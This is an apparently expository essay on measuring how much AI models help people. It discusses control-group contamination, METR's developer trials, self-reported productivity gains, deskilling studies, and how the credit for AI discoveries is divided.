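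Some participants in the comparison group use AI at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that people who may not use AI during a session can turn to a commercial chatbot "after hours" and return with the answer. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so a participant who follows an "internet only" rule may still read a model's output without asking for it, and some of the pages in the results are AI-written too. Participants can also pass on what they learned from the system, as when a programmer who has it explains a trick over lunch to one who doesn't.

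Contamination occurs when members of the comparison group use AI themselves, although they were meant to work without it. Spillover, a form of the interference discussed earlier, occurs when they benefit from somebody else's use of AI. Using a chatbot at home is contamination, and so is reading an AI answer in search results, even if the participant didn't mean to cheat. Getting a tip that a colleague got from a chatbot is spillover, as is reading a web page written with AI. A firewall can block a chatbot and a log can record visits to one, but neither does much to prevent or detect spillover, because web pages carry no reliable sign that they were written with AI and a participant may not know where a colleague's tip came from.

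Contamination depends on what the control condition allows. The programmer's 55% chance of success with the rival model is the intended comparison if the rules let her use that model, but it is a contaminated result if they forbid all AI models.

### What people who run these trials do about it

Published accounts of AI trials often leave out what went wrong, so Paskov and colleagues asked the people who ran them. They found researchers through a review of published trials and by asking each interviewee for further names. They contacted 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably never be made public. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not apply to trials that developers run internally.

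The interviewees found control conditions hard to choose because people add an AI model to their existing tools rather than replace one of them with it. They advised starting from the question the trial has to answer, and perhaps consulting the people who will use the result. Some wanted the field to agree on standard sets of permitted tools for common settings such as academic research, so that results could be compared across trials.

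On contamination and spillover, they worried most about classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where participants see one another every day. They suggested several precautions:

- giving participants locked-down laptops and blocking AI sites on the network
- monitoring the comparison group's use of AI and removing people who break the rules
- keeping the groups apart, by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from scattered places
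- offering an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to using AI without a penalty and researchers can exclude their data

A locked-down laptop can only block AI use on that laptop. An amnesty can help researchers learn about AI use elsewhere, but only if participants tell the truth, which they are more likely to do if their pay no longer depends on the answer. Several interviewees preferred to rely on incentives that reward compliance. However, researchers who want to imitate a determined attacker may offer a bonus for finishing the task, which gives the comparison group a reason to use AI.

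McCaslin and colleagues assume that precautions will not prevent all contamination. They suggest that researchers consider keeping the comparison group away from certain search engines and websites, and that they monitor what participants do. They also suggest reporting the precautions and any notable breaches, and discussing how these may have affected the result. This guidance is preliminary because the standard itself covers automated tests of models, not trials with people.

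*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets stricter guidelines, under which researchers define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks, and measure it with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Where colleagues are likely to share what they learn, it recommends assigning whole teams to one condition. This keeps most tips within a group but requires more participants, because ten teammates provide less independent evidence than ten strangers. It also recommends, on ethical grounds, giving the comparison group access to the AI afterwards. That might reduce the temptation to cheat, since participants would know they would get access later.

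### How secret use dilutes the result

Suppose programmers succeed 60% of the time with AI model X and 40% of the time without any AI. A trial of X forbids its comparison group of 100 programmers from using any AI model, but 30 of them secretly use X. Those 30 have 18 successes and the other 70 have 28, so the group scores 46% instead of 40%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 14.

In general, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by the difference in uptake, which is the share of people using X in the group given it minus the share using it in the comparison group. Here the measured uplift is 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14 points. A researcher who knows the uptake in both groups can find the true uplift by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in uptake, which gives 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points. The same method works if some people ignore the model they were given. If 10%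 of the first group never opened X, that group would score 58% and the measured uplift would be 12 points. The difference in uptake would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the true uplift would still be 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points.

Statisticians call the undivided figure the intention-to-treat effect, because it compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. The divided figure is the complier average causal effect. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend the undivided figure as the main result and the divided one as a check.

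The correction doesn't restore the precision lost to contamination. A trial needs roughly twice as many participants to detect 14 points as to detect 20. Dividing by 0.7 also widens the margin of error, so 14 points give or take 10 becomes 20 give or take 14. If 90% of the comparison group used X, the measured uplift would be only 2 points, and the correction would multiply every chance fluctuation by ten. If everyone used it, the correction would require dividing by zero.

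The correction also depends on several assumptions. In every row of this table, the true average uplift of X over working without AI is 20 points, and 30% of the comparison group secretly use it.

| What happens | Comparison group's score | Measured uplift | Corrected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 46% | 14 points | 20 points |
| Secret users get only half the benefit of X | 43% | 17 points | 24.3 points |
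| The others lose heart and score 35% | 42.5% | 17.5 points | 25 points |
| The others pick up tips from users of X and score 45% | 49.5% | 10.5 points | 15 points |
| Only a third of the secret users admit it | 46% | 14 points | 15.6 points |
| The weakest programmers are the ones who cheat | 52% | 8 points | 11.4 points |

The correction assumes that secret use helps as much as open use. Somebody who asks X a few questions on her phone in the evening probably benefits less than somebody who works with it all day. If secret users reach only 50%, the correction still counts them as full users and overshoots. It would also overshoot if they used a weaker model than X.

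Group assignment must also affect results only through the use of X. Participants know which group they are in, because researchers can't disguise the absence of a chatbot. The *Principles and Guidelines* describe people who become discouraged when they learn they won't get AI, and others who work harder to prove they don't need it. Discouragement makes the corrected figure too high, and extra effort makes it too low. Training only one group to use AI can also distort the figure if the training teaches something about the task, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both.

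The correction doesn't account for spillover, because it assumes that the 70 programmers who obeyed the rules got no help from anyone who had X. If tips raise their score to 45%, that score includes part of the benefit of X even though they never used it, and dividing by 0.7 doesn't recover that part.

Researchers also have to know how many people in the comparison group used AI anyway. If 30 out of 100 did and only 10 admit it, researchers will divide the measured effect by 0.9 instead of 0.7 and recover less than a third of the effect lost to contamination.

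Even when all of these conditions hold, the corrected figure is the average uplift for people whose use of X depended on their assigned group. It is the average for everyone only if X helps the cheats just as much, and it may help them more if they cheat because they are struggling. In the last row of the table, the 30 cheats would have scored 20% without X and the others 48.6%, which still averages 40%. Everybody scores 60% with X. The corrected uplift of 11.4 points is right for the programmers who obeyed the rules, but the cheats gained 40 points. Because the cheats used X, the trial's data don't include their scores without it.

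Removing people who broke the rules, as some of Paskov's interviewees suggested, doesn't solve this, because random assignment makes two groups alike only if researchers keep everyone in them. After the removal, the comparison group would contain only the stronger programmers, who score 48.6%, while the group with X would still contain its share of weak ones. The difference would again be 11.4 points.

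If some of the people who have X don't use it, the correction also requires that nobody would use X only when forbidden to. That is probably safe to assume, but the other conditions could all plausibly fail, and their failures would push the corrected figure in different directions, so it isn't reliably an upper or a lower limit. Preventing the cheating is much better, if the trial has the resources to do so.

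### A closely policed trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, worked hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks with harmless materials. Together, the tasks stand in for the steps of making a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet.

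Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but could not post on them or use email, messaging apps or chat rooms. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, and software recorded how participants used them. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, both on the devices and on the network, including the AI answers in search engines. The groups worked in separate spaces. Outside the sessions, nobody was allowed to study the tasks, and the internet group was not allowed to get help from AI. The researchers could not enforce these two rules, because participants went home to their own computers after each four-hour session.

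When asked at the end of the study whether they had ever used an AI tool during it, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four who reported using AI changed none of the conclusions. If, pessimistically, all seven who didn't answer had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or about 14%, and correcting for this would raise any measured effect by about a sixth. That probably overcorrects for the people who did answer, since none of them reported using AI in more than a quarter of sessions. However, some participants may have lied, and nobody can count the AI-written pages they read on permitted sites.

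The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). AI looked most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference of 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1). The differences on the other four tasks ranged from −2.8 to 6.3 points, and every interval included zero.

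Other measures were more favorable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they added later, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate decrease to a large increase in the chance of success.

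Contamination does not explain the main result well. Correcting for it makes a difference larger but can't reverse it, and the internet group was slightly ahead. Even the pessimistic correction would only raise the upper end of the interval from 6.9 points to about 8.

The shortage of successes is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI added nothing, but fairly strong evidence that it added much less than the planned 22 points. That conclusion applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and newer models are far more capable.

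The choice of control condition may have affected the result more than any cheating did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. If the researchers had barred the internet group from video sites, that group would probably have done worse, and AI would have looked more useful.

### A clean comparison or a realistic one

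Outside a trial, hardly anyone works the way the internet group did. A novice with no subscription to a leading AI model can still ask on a forum, write to a scientist or call a friend who studied biology, and she sees AI answers whenever she searches the web. If any of this helps, 6.6% is too low a baseline for her, and comparing against it overstates what the AI model would add.

Hong and colleagues chose these limits to imitate a novice who learns without outside help. This is reasonable up to a point for a harmful task, since somebody planning a crime has good reason not to discuss it with strangers. Removing the AI answers from search results is harder to defend, because an attacker can read them without telling anyone about the plan. The comparison group should keep these answers unless the question is what AI as a whole adds.

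Another design would give both groups every ordinary means of getting help and withhold only the AI models from one of them. The groups would still differ in just one respect, and both would be more like people outside a study. But a scientist who answers a participant's email, or a stranger who replies on a forum, may have asked a chatbot first. The comparison group would be more realistic, but there would be more spillover, which the researchers could neither block nor measure. Paskov and colleagues describe the same tension in AI trials generally. Short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to tell what caused a difference but may not reflect how people use AI in practice, while longer, more natural studies give AI more chances to reach the comparison group.

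The diluted figure is sometimes the right one to use. Suppose an employer is considering buying X for all its programmers, 30% of whom already pay for it themselves. Buying it would raise their average success rate from 46% to 60%, a gain of 14 points. Correcting this to 20 would be a mistake, because 30% of the programmers would be using X even without the purchase. The 14-point figure is wrong only if someone reports it as the uplift of X over working without AI.

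A realistic comparison also goes out of date faster. If 60% of the programmers were paying for X a year later, the purchase would be worth only 8 points, though X would be just as useful. Anyone who tracked the realistic figure from year to year might conclude that the model was becoming less powerful, when the figure had fallen because more people had the model.

A trial could include both kinds of comparison group. In the example, programmers with X would score 60%, programmers left to their usual habits 46%, and closely policed programmers 40%. The 6-point gap between the last two would show how much X already contributes to ordinary work. However, policed groups are becoming harder to recruit because some people now refuse to work without AI. Detecting a small gap also takes a very large trial. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting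 a 22-point difference. By the same statistical standard, detecting the 6-point gap would take more than a thousand people in each group.

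## When people no longer work as they did without it

In the running example, the programmer has a 40% chance of meeting her target with today's web and no AI model. That figure could describe someone who has never used a model or someone who used X every day for two years and lost access to it this morning, and the two may not do equally well. The second programmer may have let some skills lapse, taken on projects that make sense only with X, or become unwilling to do the task by hand. Taking X away reverses none of this, so it doesn't make her the programmer she would have been if she had never had it.

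### Developers who would rather not work without AI

METR has run two randomized trials with open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on projects they knew well, having worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

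The developers worked on 246 tasks, and the tasks done with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This trial had a fairly good "without" condition. The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so access to AI could not affect what they worked on. Most of them were still used to working by hand, and only 44% had ever used Cursor. The result applies to experts working in large, familiar code bases with the models of early 2025, which are far behind today's.

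METR began the second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how AI was affecting developers' speed by then.

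The main problem was that developers had become less willing to work without AI. Many now used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, and more developers turned the study down because it meant doing half their work by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the lower pay probably contributed. Among developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

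A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Refusals have a similar effect on the running example. Suppose that X adds 30 points for half of all programmers and 10 points for the other half, which averages 20. If two-thirds of the first half refuse to work without X, the average among the rest of the programmers is 15 points. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the two groups in the trial similar to each other but not to the people who refused.

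For these reasons METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, although only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Two other problems probably also make the estimates too low. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the average time for work without AI comes out too low. Developers with agents also often did something else while they waited, which made their hours hard to count.

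METR's argument assumes that people who refuse to work without AI gain more from it than others. They probably do, but they may misjudge how much it helps them, as the developers in the first trial did when they believed AI was saving them time but it was slowing them down. People may also refuse because they find working without AI tedious, even if they gain little from using it.

METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none, so that nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks. However, half the participants would then have to give up AI completely, and even more people would probably refuse to take part. METR has also considered running shorter trials and paying more. In its survey of technical workers, described below, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak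 evidence, but it suggests that recruiting such people could be expensive.

METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no new trial with a no-AI condition between February and mid-November 2026. The pilot that followed, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

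Participants in the pilot did not have to work without AI and could not choose easier tasks. But the pilot measured the uplift of one model over another, like X's 5-point advantage over its rival. To calculate uplift over working without AI, METR would also need to measure how much Opus 4.6 adds, and would face the earlier recruitment problem again.

### How long it would have taken and what it was worth

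If people won't work without AI, researchers can ask them to imagine doing so. They might ask "How long would this work have taken without AI?" or "How much less value would you have produced?" The first question covers only the tasks the person did with AI, while the second allows for her having done something else without it.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). Each takes an hour, and she writes four of each in an eight-hour day. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each type of work, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

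Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes her 33% faster at it. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand instead of eight, which makes her 50% faster at that. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a large number of either is worth little without the other. By that formula, the value of her day rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

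In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the three measures are further apart.

| What AI does | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Makes pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The gain on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while the gain on new tasks is too high because it assumes the engineer would have done all the same work by hand without AI. Economists have known a version of this result since the 1920s from measuring the cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. The result holds only if people choose the tasks that produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each one. If they are wrong about the speedup, as the developers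 in METR's first trial were, the order of the three measures can change.

The gap is widest for tasks that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Suppose the programmer works 40 hours a week and spends four of them having X build a website for her project. Building the website by hand would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. X doesn't speed up her other 36 hours of work. The week's output would therefore have taken 156 hours without X, so she can truthfully say that she is 3.9 times as fast.

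Without X, though, she would have spent those four hours on her ordinary work, not three weeks on a website. If the website is worth as much as six hours of that work, X has raised the value of her week from 40 hours of ordinary work to 42, an increase of 5%. Both answers are correct, but an employer who used the first to decide how many programmers to hire would make a bad mistake.

Between February and April 2026, METR put both kinds of question to 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways, such as how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a larger gap because it thought more people would have switched to projects like the website.

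Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

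Another way to estimate the "without" side is to use an AI model. METR collected 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A model read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time each person had spent and got time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, but METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against.

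METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because of Cadillac tasks. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and said the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall, even if every task was worth doing.

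Epoch AI applied a similar method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken an engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each day worked by each of 41 core contributors. The share of those days with work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% figure comes from only 101 days of work. The share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026.

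When the estimated time for a day's work exceeds 24 hours, it cannot describe what the engineer would have done that day without AI. Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The rise is still good evidence that these engineers began producing much more code per day. It is weaker evidence of how much more useful their daily work became. The three models' time estimates also often differed, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

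Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to estimate the value of AI-assisted code from its quantity, without asking anyone to imagine a day without AI. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The argument relies on researchers using their time sensibly, so that if extra code were nearly worthless, they would stop producing it and do something else.

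That assumption is open to question, and other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the formula gives about 2.1 instead of 2.8. People may also enjoy using AI to make things that add little to their research, such as a tool Kwa mentions that maps all the tasks in a project. His own central estimate is about 2.5 times. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code than those without it, but their releases of new software did not increase in proportion.

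Self-reports can differ even more from the progress of a whole organization. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls at Anthropic, staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on a benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same gain for a company. Progress also depends on computing power, so the two figures could differ even if the staff were right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic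 in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

A study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that people who lose AI may no longer be able to do what they could do before they had it. So far we have assumed that they can. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

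Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, when they worked without it. With AI, the rate was 25.3% of 734 examinations.

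A researcher who arrived after the system was in place would compare 25.3% with 22.4% and conclude that AI helped by about 3 points, while one who had the earlier figure would compare 25.3% with 28.4% and conclude that patients were about 3 points worse off than before AI. Either gap could be due to chance. The 6-point fall in unaided detection is less likely to be, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

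The fall doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, Budzyń and colleagues did not randomize the introduction of AI and compared only the three months before it with the three months after, in one country. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have made a difference. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the AI was off, which would weaken the comparison just as much.

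If the doctors did get worse, earlier randomized trials may have overstated what AI adds to ordinary practice. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, notes that the doctors in those trials may already have been using AI regularly. Their unaided results would then have been worse than those of doctors who had never used it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found no such loss. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For seven less experienced doctors, the figures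 were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so other changes over the same period could have hidden a loss or a gain. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". It remains unclear whether experienced doctors lose skill from using AI.

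The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly choose who gets help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports Shen and Tamkin's randomized experiment with 52 software developers. Some could use AI during a learning task and some could not, and everyone then took a test without it. The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010), and had not finished the learning task significantly faster. Developers who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest, but this finding is less secure because participants chose how to use the AI, and weaker developers may have handed over more.

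This trial was small, and it measured what people learned from one task, not what they had forgotten after years on the job. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result. About 1,000 high-school students did mathematics exercises, some with a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tutor raised their scores on the exercises by 48%, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

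AI doesn't always have this effect. In another trial from the same review, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The participants did the work and the AI commented on it, which is more like what a good teacher does.

People's lower scores after using AI could reflect lost learning or differences in who chose to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, and then alone again. In the last round, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomized how much the help cost, but people decided whether to ask for it, and those who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask.

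Skills that never form cause a different baseline problem from skills that fade. The Polish doctors had a record from before AI, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare their later results with their earlier ones. A programmer who learned her trade with X has no such record. If she reaches 30% without X, a researcher can't tell from her results whether she would have reached 40% had she learned without it.

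### When both errors happen at once

Suppose that after two years of using X, programmers still reach 60% with it but only 35% without it, instead of the 40% they would have reached had they never used it. A trial that takes X away from half of them will measure an uplift of 25 points instead of 20. The refusals described earlier lower the estimate by 5 points, so if the loss of skill is the same for everyone, the two errors cancel.

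| | Skills intact | Unaided skill down by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part | 20 points | 25 points |
| Two-thirds of those who gain most refuse | 15 points | 20 points |

In the last cell, the errors happen to cancel, so the trial gives the original answer of 20 points. A researcher who saw only that result could not tell that anything had gone wrong. In practice the errors would rarely cancel exactly, and they might not be independent. If the people who refuse are the ones who have lost the most skill, their absence also removes some of the inflation.

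Lost skill inflates uplift only if it hurts people more when they work without AI than when they work with it. A programmer who can no longer spot a bad suggestion may do worse in both conditions. If she falls from 60% to 55% with X and from 40% to 35% without it, the measured uplift is still 20 points. The Polish figures could be an example, since the doctors found fewer adenomas after AI arrived whether or not they were using it.

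The same ambiguity affects METR's two trials. The 16 developers in the first trial took an estimated 19% longer with AI, while the ten of them who returned for the second took an estimated 18% less time with it. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, and better models are the obvious explanation. But the estimate compares time with AI to time without it, so it would also have shifted toward a speedup if developers had become slower at working without AI. Developers with about ten years' experience probably didn't forget much in a few months, though they may have become less patient. To separate the two explanations, METR would need to know how long the same kind of task took without AI in each period.

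Whether the 25 points in the table are a mistake depends on the decision they are used for. An employer who wants to know what will happen if she cancels her subscription to X tomorrow should use 25, because her programmers will drop from 60% to 35%, at least until they get back into practice. If she wants to know whether subscribing two years ago made them better at meeting such targets, she should use 20, because without X they would still be at 40%.

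Researchers who want the second figure could give people a few weeks of practice without AI before testing them. That might restore skills that have faded, but it would help less with skills people never learned. Volunteers would also have to give up AI for weeks instead of for a single task, and METR had trouble finding enough people willing to give it up for half their tasks.

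## When the system's discoveries remain after it is removed

If an employer cancels the programmer's subscription to X, she can still find the method X discovered on the web, so her chance of meeting the target without any AI model is 40%, not 25%. The method is also available to people who have never used an AI model, whereas the habits and lost skills that come from years of working with X affect only the people who used it.

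### Two ways to divide 35 points

The programmer's chance is 25% with no AI model and no published method. With X and the published method, it is 60%. Some of those 35 points come from having the tool and some from knowing what it discovered. To divide them, we also need her chance with X if nobody had published the method. Suppose it is 55%, which matches the rival model's score only by coincidence. She does nearly as well without the publication because X can often rediscover the method or something close to it.

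| | Method not published | Method published |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 25% | 40% |
| X | 55% | 60% |

There are two routes from 25% to 60%. Write Y(a, m) for her chance of success, where a is 1 if she has X and m is 1 if the method is public. Then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = 20 + 15

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] = 30 + 5

In each line the tool's share comes first and the method's second. The shares differ between the lines because either the tool or the method could supply 10 of the points. Only the tool can supply another 20, and only the method can supply another 5. The first line counts the 10 shared points as the method's, and the second counts them as the tool's. Statisticians have known about this since at least 1992, when James Robins and Sander Greenland distinguished two versions of every "direct" and "indirect" effect,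 which differ when the two causes interact.

No further data would tell us which split is right, because the four numbers answer four different questions:

- If all AI models vanished today, programmers who use X would lose 20 points. A trial run now, with AI off limits to the control group, measures this.
- When X was new and nobody had published the method, the same trial would have found an uplift of 30 points.
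- Publishing the method gave 15 points to programmers with no AI.
- Publishing it gave 5 points to programmers who already had X.

If the task were an attack, a government that banned AI models after the method was published could remove only 20 of the 35 points, whereas a ban before publication could have prevented all 35. The 15-point figure is therefore the most important for a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, because no restriction on the model can remove that gain from people who have the method. To divide credit between the tool and the method, one could average the two splits, as the Shapley value does, which gives the tool 25 points and the method 10.

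In principle, a trial with four groups could fill in the whole table, but the left-hand column would be difficult. People who know the method can't unlearn it, so the researchers would have to recruit programmers who have never heard of it and keep them away from web pages that explain it. They would also need an old copy of X, since the training data for newer versions probably describes the method.

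### A smaller uplift from a more useful system

Suppose that half of all programmers have X, the other half have no AI, and knowledge of the method spreads equally through both groups.

| Programmers who know the method | Success with X | Success without AI | Uplift in a trial | Average gain over a world with neither X nor the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 15 points |
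| Half | 57.5% | 32.5% | 25 points | 20 points |
| All | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 25 points |

As the method spreads, the uplift falls by a third while the benefit to programmers as a whole rises by two-thirds. Someone who saw only the uplift from each year's trial would think X was becoming less useful. The uplift could fall in the same way if X had got worse, so researchers should report both groups' scores as well as the difference. Here both scores rise, which a worse X would not explain.

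If trial results affect a company's reputation or sales, developers also have a reason to keep discoveries secret. A developer would continue to show an uplift of 30 points if it kept the method to itself, but only 20 if it published it. Under a safety policy with an uplift threshold, developers instead have a reason to publish, since publishing a discovery could bring a model's uplift below the threshold without making anyone less capable.

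The uplift falls only when people without AI can use the discovery. If only an AI model could use the method, publishing it would leave the unaided programmers at 25% and raise X's users from 55% to 60%, so the measured uplift would grow from 30 points to 35.

### Go and chess players without the machine

Go is a good place to study whether people retain what they learn from AI. Professional tournaments forbid players to consult a program during a game, so their moves show what they can do without AI after learning from it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and over the next year or so other programs appeared that were stronger than any human.

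Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the program KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

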